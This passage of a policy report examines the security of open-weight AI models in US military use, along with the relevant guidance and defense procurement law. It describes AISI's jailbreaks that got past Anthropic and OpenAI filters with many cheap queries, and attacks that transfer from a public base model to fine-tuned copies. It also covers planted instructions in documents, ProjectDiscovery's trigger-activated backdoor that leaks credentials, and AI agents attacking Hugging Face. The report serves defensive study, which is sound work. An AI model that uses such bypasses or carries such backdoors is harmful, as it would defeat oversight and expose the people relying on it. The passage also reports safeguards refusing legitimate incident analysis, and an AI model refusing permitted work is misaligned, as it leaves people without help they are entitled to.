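CSIS also argues that open weights help with maintenance, because a military model may need retraining as conditions change and any qualified contractor can do that if the weights are available. With a closed model, the agency usually has to go back to the original company. The Army faced a comparable problem when it bought a new assault aircraft. It turned down a bid that was $3.6 billion lower because the bidder had not fully met its requirements for an open design, and chose a company that would hand over the technical data needed for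 repairs. CSIS calls its evidence preliminary and does not settle how well open models would suit systems that have to withstand attack.

Closed models may also refuse legitimate work. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had driven the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The company first tried closed models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Fortune (2026) identified these closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

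Hugging Face then used its own servers to run GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The job took hours instead of the usual days, and the attacker's data and the credentials in the log stayed on Hugging Face's network. It advised other defenders to have a model ready that they can run themselves, but said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

An agency investigating a breach could face the same refusals. It might avoid them by arranging special access with the vendor. The Next Web describes an Anthropic program, Project Glasswing, that lets vetted organizations use the company's cyber models to find and fix security flaws without receiving the weights, but the vendor still decides who qualifies. Hugging Face's experience is good evidence for having a local model, but it doesn't show how easily an adversary could attack that model.

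### Whether openness improves security

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that openness makes AI more secure. In Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026), he says outside researchers can inspect open models, find their weaknesses and build defenses. He also warns that a world relying on one model would have a "single point of attack".

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026) makes both arguments at greater length. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 signatories on the day of its release, CBS News later reported more than 70, and Microsoft listed more than 270 by August 3. The signatories include Nvidia, Palantir, Scale and EdgeRunner, which all have a commercial interest in government systems built on open models. Anthropic, which did not sign, has the opposite interest because it sells access to closed models.

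Mazin Gilbert of the Agentic AI Foundation argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that people can fix flaws in open models because everyone can see them. Inspection clearly helps in ordinary software such as Linux, where a programmer changes the faulty lines and users install the new version. A language model has no such lines, so the developer has to train it further, and every agency with a derivative then has to repeat its own fine-tuning on the new base or find another fix. Adversaries can also see the flaw before an agency has fixed its own model.

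Huang's warning about a single point of attack is an argument for using a variety of models. Open weights increase variety only if agencies choose different base models. If a dozen agencies all fine-tuned Nemotron, one weakness in it might affect them all. Agencies that all rented the same closed model would have the same problem.

### The case against

The letter's signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified copies are hard to trace. Amodei gives these risks more weight. He argues that it is very difficult to put guardrails on open models or monitor their use, and that nobody can withdraw them after release. He also disputes the letter's claim that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Instead of banning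 open models, he would require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Amodei worries about people using open models for cyberattacks or biological weapons and doesn't discuss attacks on an agency's derivative, but his point about withdrawal applies to those attacks too. A company that finds a serious weakness in a closed model can replace the model on its own servers. Attackers can then no longer practice on the old version, whereas they could keep practicing on an old public model. If Meta fixed a weakness in Llama, adversaries might even learn from the announcement what to look for in derivatives that agencies had not yet updated.

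His point about monitoring also matters to an agency, because an adversary can practice attacks on a downloaded model without anyone noticing. Recent tests of closed models give some idea of how much monitoring helps.

### Attacks on closed models

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) attacks leading companies' models so the companies can fix them. It found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested.

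Some closed models have become much harder to jailbreak. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team needed about 10 minutes to jailbreak the older one, using an attack that was already public, and more than seven hours for the newer one. He credits the improvement mainly to the companies' investment in safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly harder to jailbreak.

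The companies have focused this investment on a few dangers. For one model, Davies's team took about five hours to get help with biological misuse but about 10 minutes to get other kinds of harmful answers. An agency that pays for a closed model may therefore get strong protection against requests its staff would never make, but much less against a planted instruction to leave a warehouse out of a summary. Closed models can resist planted instructions for other reasons, as GPT-5 mostly did in Hofer and colleagues' tests.

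Davies also reports much less progress on models whose weights the attacker can change. That is mainly a problem of misuse.

AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* shows that an attacker using only queries can get past the separate filters that Anthropic and OpenAI run to block harmful requests. In more than 3,700 hours of earlier attacks by people, Anthropic's filters had been fully defeated only once. AISI's automated method used only one piece of information from each attempt, whether the filter had blocked it. It eventually got past both companies' filters, even on harmful questions that had not been used to develop the attack.

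| Target | Queries | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's filters | 660,000 | $330 |
| OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5 | 800,000 | $210 |

The low cost does not include the months AISI spent developing the method. The companies had also exempted AISI's accounts from bans. On an ordinary account, so many blocked requests would probably have ended the attack early. Both companies have since added defenses against it. AISI recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, because a filter that judges each request separately can miss this kind of attack.

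If the filter were public, an attacker could make the same 800,000 attempts on a private copy, where nobody could count them or close the account. Keeping a model closed did not stop AISI's attack, but it gave the companies a chance to notice a similar attack and respond. An agency that runs the filters itself on a closed network benefits less from this, because outsiders can't send them queries. It would benefit mainly when adversaries practiced on the company's public service and the company noticed.

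A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, but *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that this loss is much smaller in more capable models, and that AISI's method caused almost none. An agency therefore can't count on a successful attack producing useless answers.

### How far the comparison with cryptography holds

The letter's signatories write that open-source software has shown "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Cryptography is an even better example. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knew how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. The US government follows this principle when it protects classified data with AES, a cipher whose design anyone can read. The shortest AES key has 128 bits, so the number of possible keys is

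$$2^{128}\approx 3.4\times 10^{38}$$

A computer trying a trillion keys a second would need about five billion billion years, on average, to find the right one. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut, but experts have searched for decades without finding one that would matter in practice.

An agency should plan as if its adversaries know which base model it used, because a vendor may announce the name or soldiers may lose a laptop that reveals it. A system that is safe only while the name stays secret probably won't be safe for long.

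The comparison fails because the private changes from fine-tuning, the obvious candidate for the key, don't protect a model the way a key protects a message. In the earlier Llama 3 8B example, LoRA trained 6,815,744 numbers. At 16 bits each, they make a secret of about 109 million bits, some 850,000 times as long as the AES key, but an attacker can succeed without learning any of them. Decrypting a message with an AES key that has a single wrong bit produces gibberish. In Tan and colleagues' tests, however, a public base was often similar enough to its derivative for an attack to succeed.

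PGP-Guard uses a random key, but some prompts still worked on protected models even though the attacker didn't know the key. Nobody has shown how much secrecy, or what kind, would be enough to protect a fine-tuned model.

Experts trust AES encryption because their public attempts to break it keep failing, whereas AISI has found a way to break every model it has tested. An agency that suspects someone has stolen an AES key can switch to a new one almost at once. To replace a compromised fine-tuned model, the agency has to fine-tune again, and many of the old attacks may still work if it starts from the same base.

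Controls outside the model can come closer to Kerckhoffs's standard. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* argues that security depends on the whole agent, including its permissions and logs, not only on whether the weights are open. If a database accepts changes only from users who hold a cryptographic key, an assistant without a key can't alter any record, even if an adversary has the assistant's exact weights and all the database's code. A key can't protect the assistant's summaries this way, because the assistant has to read the documents it summarizes, including any text an adversary has planted in them.

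## What government security guidance says about public weights

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies have published detailed advice on running AI systems safely. They tell organizations to restrict access to a model's weights, check where the model came from and test it after changing it. But their two main documents contain no advice on what to do when an adversary has already downloaded the base model.

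Four questions show how closely a security document deals with this exposure:

- Does it distinguish a public base from private weights?
- Does it cover an adversary who holds the base?
- Does it call for testing whether attacks built on the base work on the derivative?
- Does it call for a record of the model's origin?

### Running a model that someone else developed

Of the government guidance, NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) applies most closely to the military systems described earlier. NSA wrote it with two other US agencies and the national cybersecurity centers of the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. It is for organizations that use their own servers or a private cloud to run AI systems developed elsewhere, especially in "high-threat, high-value environments". A command running a fine-tuned Llama on a closed network fits that description.

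The agencies call the weights "the essence of the AI system" and devote a section to protecting them. They recommend storing the weights in an isolated part of the network, turning off hardware connections the system doesn't need, and making software return only the data a task requires. They also advise encrypting the weights and requiring two authorized people to act together to access them.

This advice treats the weights as a secret. The agencies explain that weights represent expensive computing, potentially sensitive training data and improvements in training methods. Those reasons fit a company protecting a model it trained itself. When an agency fine-tunes Llama, Meta has already paid for most of the computing and released the resulting weights to the public. The agency's secret is mainly what its private data added. The sections on weights, validation, monitoring and maintenance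 don't mention public weights.

The agencies advise testing a model thoroughly "after modification", using methods such as adversarial testing, which is the closest their guidance comes to a transfer test. This advice covers fine-tuned models, but a team could follow it without attacking the base, and the results might then make the model look more secure than it is. In Tan and colleagues' main test, the guided method, which used the public base and practice models, succeeded more often than Greedy Coordinate Gradient did with the derivatives' own weights.

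Some of the other advice would also help less than an agency might expect. The agencies recommend watching for frequent or repetitive inputs, which can signal an automated attack, but this won't catch an adversary who practices on a downloaded copy. They also recommend preparing to return quickly to the last good version of a model if an attacker compromises the current one, but the older version may have the same weakness if both came from the same base.

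The agencies tell organizations to get a threat model, a description of who might attack the system and how, from its primary developer. This recommendation could cover the exposure directly, but it isn't obvious who the primary developer of a derivative is. Meta did most of the training but may have no contract with the agency using the model, so that agency would probably have to ask the contractor that did the fine-tuning. A useful threat model would assume that the adversary has the exact base weights, can fine-tune practice copies and may never query the deployed system.

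### Training data and model lineage

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) builds on the earlier document and involved most of the same partners. Its intended readers include defense contractors and owners of national security systems, which handle classified information or support military and intelligence work.

In this document, the agencies warn that bad data can harm "any additional models that rely on compromised models as a foundation". They are concerned with data poisoning, in which someone plants false or malicious material in a model's training data. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy expired domains on the list and change what developers download from them. The agencies estimate that an effective attack costs roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for some.

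A derivative model can also inherit weaknesses that nobody planted, such as a tendency to follow instructions hidden in a document. The agencies don't discuss these weaknesses.

The guidance recommends that organizations establish where a model came from by getting assurances about the training data from the base model's developer and taking care to "track the training data used in various model lineages". Developers of open-weight models often keep their training data secret, so an agency may be able to record only which base it used. That record would still be useful, because when researchers publish a weakness in gpt-oss, the agency can find every system it built on gpt-oss and test those first.

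The agencies also suggest combining several distinct models and using the answer they agree on, so that poisoned data in one model doesn't decide the result. Combining three derivatives of Llama might give an agency little protection against jailbreaks, because in Chang and colleagues' experiment, chat models made from the same base failed on nearly the same prompts.

The agencies advise that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input. They give no similar rule for the weights of a model trained on classified documents, although comparing those weights with the public base weights can reveal something about the documents.

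NSA and its partners have since published guidance on AI supply chains that covers training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*. The risks for models include tampering, such as hidden backdoors and malware, and evasion attacks, which use inputs crafted to fool a model. Evasion attacks are easier to prepare when the base model is public.

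### NIST's catalogue and draft controls

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the categories of attack that NIST's other AI security documents build on. They warn that organizations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models, including models they fine-tune themselves. The warning seems to be mainly about tampering, because it directly follows a sentence about attackers inserting Trojans, or hidden malicious functions, into AI system components.

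The catalogue also has a section on attacks that transfer between models. NIST describes the whole document as voluntary and doesn't recommend how much risk an organization should accept. Vassilev and colleagues give a good reason to test with full access to a model, which is to see how it holds up against the worst-case attacker. An agency that tests its derivative only by sending it queries is preparing for an attacker who knows less than a real adversary would.

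NIST is also writing more practical guidance. Federal agencies choose their security measures, called controls, from a NIST list, SP 800-53. NIST plans a series of "overlays" that adapt these controls to AI, and in January it published an outline of the first one (NIST, 2026), which covers using and fine-tuning AI that forecasts or classifies, known as predictive AI. The outline gives two example systems. One screens job applicants, and the other predicts equipment failures from sensor data, which militaries also use AI to do.

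The outline includes a control to stop attackers from taking information about a model out of the system. NIST says this information can help attackers build more sophisticated attacks, and it quotes its own catalogue: "the more the attacker knows, the more they can extract". The same reasoning applies to a public base model, but this control doesn't cover that risk because attackers can learn about the base without taking anything from the agency.

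Other controls in the outline could also help an agency deal with the exposure. Under one, developers would model threats and track vulnerabilities in the model, whether the agency or an outside vendor trained it. Another would keep a model out of service until it met the organization's standards, which could include resistance to known attacks. An agency could use these standards to set a maximum share of attacks built on the base model that may also work on the fine-tuned model.

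A third proposed control would restrict inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. This is a poor fit for intelligence work because an analyst's assistant may have to read captured documents that an adversary wrote.

NIST also proposes controls on provenance (where a component came from) and authenticity, but its outline doesn't explain how to apply them to a model.

NIST planned to release the first full drafts by the end of June 2026 and finish the series in 2027. On October 20, the project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still listed only a 2025 concept paper and the January outline. (NIST renamed the project because a September executive order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) The volume on adapting generative AI, which would be most relevant to a fine-tuned chatbot, was still only planned.

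A second, broader project is also unfinished. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) drafts security priorities for organizations that need to protect AI systems, use AI for cyber defense or resist attacks that use AI. NIST held three working sessions on the draft in spring 2026 and, according to its project page, *Cyber SI Profile*, is still reviewing public comments.

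NIST's documents are not enough to determine what a military system needs. NIST writes its guidelines for federal information outside national security, and the overlay outline is based on a system where a security failure would have only a moderate impact. The Defense Department has its own guide to tailoring cybersecurity risk management for AI.

### How the documents compare

The table gives the answers for the two NSA documents, NIST's catalogue and the overlay outline.

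| Document | Public base and private weights distinguished? | Adversary who holds the base? | Transfer test from base to derivative? | Record of the model's origin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) | No | No | No, only adversarial testing "after modification" | Yes, confirm "each artifact's origin and integrity" |
| *AI Data Security* (2025) | Partly: foundation models and models built on them, but not public and private | No | No | Yes, track data across "model lineages" |
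| *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) | Partly: notes that organizations fine-tune pre-trained models | Not among its examples of gray-box attackers | Covers transfer between models but requires no test | Requires none |
| Overlay outline for predictive AI (January 2026) | No | No | No, but includes threat modeling and penetration testing | Proposed, without details |

The documents are most helpful on a model's origin and least helpful on an adversary who has the base model's weights. An agency could follow all of NSA's advice and still not know how many attacks built on the public model would work on its own fine-tuned model.

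The guidance doesn't tell agencies to include the public base in their tests, though that advice would be no more specialized than some of what it already contains. The 2024 document, for instance, advises protecting hardware against emanations, the faint signals that equipment gives off. General guidance can't list every attack, and the best red teams may think of practicing on the public base anyway, but other teams may not, and the advice would apply to every agency that fine-tunes a public model.

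### What protecting the weights still achieves

When anyone can download the base weights, protecting them from theft is pointless, but it still matters to protect them from alteration and to keep everything the agency has added secret.

| Item | Can an outsider download it? | What protecting it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Base weights | Yes | Stops tampering but not study |
| LoRA adapter (the small added matrices) | No | Keeps the whole derivative private |
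| Fully fine-tuned weights | No | Keeps attackers from practicing on the actual model |
| System prompt | No | Makes attackers guess what instructions their input must compete with |
| Filters | Only if they came from a public source | Keeps attackers from practicing against private filters |
| Fine-tuning data | No | Prevents direct theft of the most sensitive documents |

A public base makes a fine-tuned model easier to steal, because a thief can copy only the adapter, download the base, and combine the two. In the earlier Llama 3 8B example, the complete model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, while the LoRA adapter takes up about 13.6 megabytes. Over a hidden connection that carries one megabit per second, copying the complete model would take almost 36 hours, but copying the adapter would take less than two minutes. An alarm for very large transfers might catch the theft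 of the complete model but miss the theft of the adapter.

An agency should therefore guard the adapter as carefully as it would a complete secret model. It could merge the adapter into the base and deploy only the combined weights, so that anyone stealing from the deployed system would have to take a much larger file. The adapter would still need protection wherever the contractor kept a copy, and someone who stole the merged weights could subtract the public base to find what had changed.

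Keeping a fine-tuned model's weights secret makes attacks less successful, but judging by Tan and colleagues' tests, the effect is probably smaller than NSA's emphasis on weights might suggest.

NSA's advice to return only the data a task needs may be more valuable for a derivative than for other models. NSA recommends this as a defense against model inversion, in which an attacker works out details of the training data from a model's outputs. Following the advice would also block tests that compare a derivative's token probabilities with those of its public base. Analysts rarely need token probabilities, so hiding them would have little effect on their work.

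NSA suggests replacing sensitive details in the fine-tuning data with realistic false ones before training. For example, an agency could change the names and coordinates in its aircraft maintenance reports and still teach the model how such reports read. Someone who extracted information from the fine-tuned model might learn that it was trained on aircraft maintenance reports, but the names and coordinates would be wrong. This would not work for a model that has to learn the real details.

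NSA also mentions differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn about a single record. The agency warns that the extra protection against membership inference can make the model less accurate.

### The ProjectDiscovery backdoor

In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on managing the risks of open-weight models. Its main warning, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, is that organizations running these models may have to supply controls that a closed model's provider would otherwise handle. The companies argue that a system's risk depends on its use and safeguards as well as its openness. Both companies signed the open letter supporting open weights, so they have reason to present the risks as manageable.

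The companies advise organizations choosing a model to "establish provenance before behavior". An organization should first use a cryptographic signature to confirm that it received the file the developer published, and only then test what the model does. If a model has no signature, the organization should record its integrity as an open risk. The companies reason that testing can show how a model behaves but can't prove which model it is.

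An experiment by the security company ProjectDiscovery shows why the order matters. Its researchers used a public dataset and a rented graphics chip to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They then ran the altered model through Codex CLI, OpenAI's tool for letting a model work on code from the command line. When the trigger appeared in its input, the model handed over the project's credentials. The researchers warned that almost nothing organizations run today would detect a backdoor like this.

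Ordinary testing would probably miss a backdoor because testers don't know the trigger, but a signature check doesn't need it. In a separate study by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, inserting a backdoor required changing only about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Such a small change could be hard to find by inspecting the weights, but it would still change the file's hash.

Agencies often need a compressed version of a model to run on a laptop. Compression changes the file, so a version that a third party compressed and uploaded won't match the original developer's signature, even if it is harmless. Downloading the signed original and compressing it in-house is safer.

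A valid signature also proves less than it may seem to.

| What happened to the base | What a signature check shows |
|---|---|
| Someone altered it and passed it off as the original | No match |
| Someone altered it and published it under their own name | A match, but with the wrong signer |
| The developer planted a backdoor or trained on poisoned data | A match |
| An adversary downloaded the same genuine model | A match on both copies |

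In the last case, the signature also helps the adversary. If the agency has announced which release it used, a match confirms that the copy the adversary practices on is identical to the agency's starting point.

The Microsoft–NVIDIA paper comes closest to addressing this problem in its advice on what to do after deployment. The companies recommend watching for new model variants and newly reported vulnerabilities, and acting promptly because adversaries may use the same information. They also recommend filters, access limits and human oversight, which an organization can update faster than it can retrain a model. This is sensible advice for an agency with a derivative model, but it covers only reported weaknesses. A foreign intelligence service that finds a weakness by studying the base model has good reason to keep it secret.

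An agency could also apply the companies' idea of an open risk to disclosure. It could record, next to the base model's name and hash, that the weights are public, that adversaries may have studied them, and whether anyone has run a transfer test on the derivative. Its security staff would then have the information in one place when a new weakness appeared.

The agency would need to guard its record of the model's origin, because an adversary who obtained a complete one would know which base to download and how to train practice models that resemble the derivative. NSA already advises keeping the hashes of each model release in a secure vault, and the record could go there too.

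## What procurement rules require

Contractors can usually ignore security guidance unless their contracts make it binding. In December 2025, Congress ordered the Defense Department to write binding security requirements for the AI it buys. But the four most relevant provisions don't explicitly require a vendor to name the public model it started from, or to test whether attacks developed on that model also work on the vendor's fine-tuned version.

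Those provisions are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. Congress passes an NDAA every year to set defense policy.

### Deadlines in the 2026 defense act

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a security policy for the Department of Defense's AI. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires a framework of security standards for AI that the department acquires, and then a rule requiring contractors to follow it. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* (U.S. Congress, 2025) bans models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) creates a team to assess models.

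| Section | Requirement | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Department-wide AI security policy | June 16, 2026 | Unclear |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on current practices | August 31, 2026 | Unclear |
| 1513 | Security framework and contracting rule | None | No public version apparent |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | June 16, 2026 | Unclear |
| 1532 | Removal of DeepSeek's models, and a ban on contractors' use of them | January 17, 2026 | Contractor ban in force; removal unclear |
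| 1533 | Model assessment team | June 1, 2026 | Unclear |
| 1533 | Lead organizations for AI applications | January 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assessments of major systems | January 1, 2028 | Not yet due |

Where the department's progress is unclear, it may still be on time, because the reports go to congressional committees and the law doesn't require the department to publish them or its internal policy. The contracting rule is different because contractors have to see it before they can follow it, but the department hasn't missed a deadline for that rule, since Congress didn't set one.

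### A contractor's derivative of an American model

Suppose a military command hires a contractor to build an assistant for 800 intelligence analysts. The contractor downloads a public American model, fine-tunes it on 50,000 classified reports and installs the result on a classified network. A foreign intelligence service downloads the same public model.

The policy required by section 1512 would apply to this assistant. The policy must address jailbreaks, prompt injection, tampering, data leakage, supply-chain attacks, model extraction (copying a model by collecting its answers) and serialization attacks (hiding malicious code in a saved model file). It must also set standards for testing and auditing.

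Congress didn't specify what testers should assume about the attacker, so a team could test the finished assistant for jailbreaks without downloading the base model.

Leaving such details out of a law makes sense because attack methods change faster than Congress can amend a statute, and the department could add a transfer test to its policy without new legislation. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) argues that these sections have high potential to speed up work on AI security. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, is mainly interested in models that pursue the wrong goals, but the sections' broad wording also allows other tests.

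Congress also pushed the department toward existing guidance. The section 1512 policy must address the adoption of industry-recognized frameworks, and the section 1513 framework must draw on NIST's SP 800 series as far as feasible. NIST's outline for AI in that series doesn't cover an adversary who has the base model's weights. If the department relies heavily on the outline, contracts could have the same gap.

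The framework must also extend the department's existing programs where feasible, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether contractors protect government information. CMMC is changing, and Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reported in September that contractors' comments would inform the changes. Law360's *DOD's Cybersecurity Program Halt Reveals Compliance Gaps* describes a halt to the next phase of the Pentagon's cybersecurity program for contractors, apparently CMMC, and suggests that this was partly because businesses were struggling to meet the existing standards. An AI security rule built on CMMC may have to wait for the reforms.

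### Whether a theft rule can protect published weights

In section 1513, Congress defined the technology to be protected as AI systems that the department acquires and every component involved in developing them, including model weights, training data and evaluation software. The contractor's fine-tuned weights and the 50,000 reports clearly qualify. The public base probably does too, because the contractor used it to develop the assistant.

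The law requires security to be proportional to the risk of someone stealing the technology or tampering with it. This is a safeguard against a literal reading, under which the contractor might have to guard a file that anyone can download. A sensible rule would therefore require the contractor to protect its copy of the base weights only from alteration, and reserve the strictest protection for the fine-tuned weights and the reports.

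A rule against theft can't make the published weights secret again. It applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the department, so it doesn't bind foreign intelligence services and may not bind the developer of the base model. Nvidia, which has an agreement for classified networks, might have to follow the rule in its work for the department, but any copies of Nemotron on foreign servers would remain there.

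Another problem is that the proportionality test measures risk by what would happen if someone stole the technology or tampered with it, and an attacker can study a public base model without doing either. An official could therefore rate the assistant as low-risk because its weights are well guarded, even if attacks developed on the base model usually work on it.

The department could avoid this by reading the law broadly. The framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of AI security, and its list of risks includes "adversarial tampering", which might be broad enough to include inputs crafted to fool a model. But the law also directs the department to weigh the benefit of each added requirement, which would include a transfer test, against how much it would slow AI development.

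Congress also told the department to prioritize the most capable AI systems that hackers are most likely to want. The contractor's assistant might rank low by that standard if it has only 8 billion parameters. But its value to an adversary comes mostly from the classified reports used to train it and the analysts who rely on it, rather than its general ability.

### The ban on DeepSeek

The mandatory ban in section 1532 covers only AI developed by DeepSeek, by its parent company High Flyer, or by companies that High Flyer owns, funds, supports or has at least a 20% stake in. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the ban more broadly, as also covering systems from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

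For other companies based in those four countries, Congress required the defense secretary only to "consider" guidance excluding their AI, so Alibaba's Qwen models, for example, aren't automatically banned. If the secretary issued such guidance for a company's models, contractors would have to stop using them on defense contracts as well.

A ban based on a developer's nationality makes sense as a defense against tampering, such as a backdoor that a company adds under pressure from its government. It also reduces dependence on a supplier that could stop providing fixes during a crisis.

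The ban does little to limit what an adversary knows. It allows the contractor's American base model, which a foreign intelligence service can study as easily as DeepSeek's models. The service might learn more from the American model if its developer published more of its training data than DeepSeek did.

The ban could make it harder for a Chinese intelligence service to obtain a base model's unpublished checkpoints and training data, which could help it build stronger attacks than the public weights alone would allow. The service might be able to get this material from DeepSeek, but it would have to steal it from an American developer. Tan and colleagues' attackers had no such material, and most of their prompts still carried over.

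The ban also gives contractors a reason to find out where a model came from. The law firm Freshfields advises that complying requires checking an AI system's origins and ownership. A model's name can be misleading about its origins. The ban covers the version of Llama that DeepSeek fine-tuned, even though Meta made the base model. The law doesn't specify whether a DeepSeek model fine-tuned by an American startup would still count as DeepSeek's.

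Once the contractor has confirmed that its base is allowed, section 1532 doesn't require it to record which base it used. Contractors can't use DeepSeek's models in performing a defense contract, including to generate synthetic training data, so the contractor in the example couldn't use one to write practice questions from the intelligence reports.

### The model assessment team

Section 1533 comes closest to requiring a transfer test. The team it creates must write a framework that includes security requirements, procedures for testing models and requirements for documenting how developers made them. A good framework would require developers to document the base model and testers to try attacks built on it, but Congress left both decisions to the team.

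The analysts could use the contractor's assistant for a year before anyone tested it against the new standard. If the contractor installed it in January 2027, the framework wouldn't be due for another five months, and the department would have until January 2028 to assess the system.

The assessments are also mandatory only for major systems. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and support military operations or other department functions. It must also be part of, or materially affect, an important information system whose breach would do serious harm. The assistant has 800 analysts, so it meets the 500-user minimum. A version for a special operations unit of 300 people would not, even if it read captured documents every day and an error could send soldiers to the wrong building.

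The framework must also let the department reuse assessments by other agencies. That could save a lot of work if two agencies use the same derivative. But results from testing only the public base might not hold for the derivative, so the department would need to check that the earlier assessment covered the exact weights it was buying.

### How the rules apply to the purchase

The table summarizes how the four sections apply to the invented assistant. Where the department hasn't published a rule, the entry gives what the law requires the rule to cover.

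| Section | Public base | Fine-tuned weights | Classified reports | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Tampering and supply-chain attacks | Extraction, jailbreaks and prompt injection | Data leakage | Standards required, attacker not specified |
| 1513 | Protection of the contractor's copy, mainly from tampering | Protection from theft and tampering | Protection from theft, exposure and poisoning | Protection of the evaluation software |
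| 1532 | Allowed, because it's American | Allowed | No use of DeepSeek's models to process them | DeepSeek's models allowed only with a waiver |
| 1533 | Possibly named in the documentation | Assessment by January 2028 | Possibly described in the documentation | Procedures due June 2027 |

The command could do more in its own contract by requiring the contractor to name the exact release it started from, keep the file's hash, and run a transfer test before delivery and after each update. The contractor could report all of this privately.

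Different provisions would apply if an intelligence agency bought the assistant. According to the Congressional Research Service, section 6601 of the same act directs NSA's director to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by other countries. Section 6603 covers publicly available models in classified environments and requires standards for testing them on criteria that include performance, safety, fairness, lawfulness and trustworthiness. The summary doesn't list security separately, but an agency could treat resistance to attacks as part of trustworthiness.

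It is also uncertain whether section 6603 was written with open weights in mind. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* gives ChatGPT and Gemini, both closed products, as examples of the models the section covers.

### Purchasing memoranda

In 2025 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued two memoranda, M-25-21 and M-25-22. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, describes them as guidance for using and acquiring AI faster. Both exclude national security systems, such as an intelligence assistant on a classified network, so neither would require the contractor to disclose the assistant's base model.

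A third memorandum, M-26-04, comes closer. It requires language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. According to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*, a vendor that didn't develop the model may have to disclose the controls it added, including fine-tuning, system prompts and filters. With that information, a buyer would at least know that the product was a derivative. This memorandum also exempts national security systems, although it encourages agencies to apply its requirements to those systems where practicable.

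In October 2026, the Pentagon gave its purchasing staff sample contract language for M-26-04. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may also ask vendors about model training, evaluations and safeguards, depending on the system's use and risk. Officials could use this to ask which base model a vendor used and how well the fine-tuned model resists attack. But the guidance is about bias and accuracy, so officials who follow it closely might not think to ask these questions.

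A Pentagon instruction that took effect on September 8 requires software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The records are meant to let the department trace software problems back to the AI that helped make the software. The instruction doesn't clearly require a similar record of the base model behind a fine-tuned system, because that base model isn't a tool for writing or testing software.

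### Presidential policy

The administration's 2025 AI Action Plan encourages open-weight models, partly because governments and businesses often have sensitive data they can't send to vendors of closed models. Apollo Research notes that the plan also directs the Defense Department, NIST and intelligence officials to refine the department's responsible AI frameworks and write a standard for AI assurance in the intelligence community. That standard could include a test of whether attacks developed on a public base model also work on systems fine-tuned from it. The plan itself places no duty on contractors.

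President Trump issued a more forceful document, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on June 5, 2026. Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement* summarizes its main requirements. Military and intelligence agencies must adapt commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, share the results with one another, and test systems for security and reliability. They must also use contract clauses to ensure that no "commercial entity or adversary" can disable, degrade or materially modify a system.

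Open weights help meet the commercial half of that last requirement, because the developer can't switch off or change a model that runs on the command's own servers.

A contract clause can do little about a foreign intelligence service that hasn't signed the contract and already has the base weights. If the service can write a document that makes the assistant give false summaries, it arguably has the ability to degrade the system, whatever the contract's terms. The agency would have to measure that ability, and a transfer test is one way to do it. Mondaq's summary mentions security tests in general but not transfer tests.

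The instruction to share could spread a weakness as well as a useful tool. Buying from many suppliers would reduce that risk only if the suppliers started from different base models.

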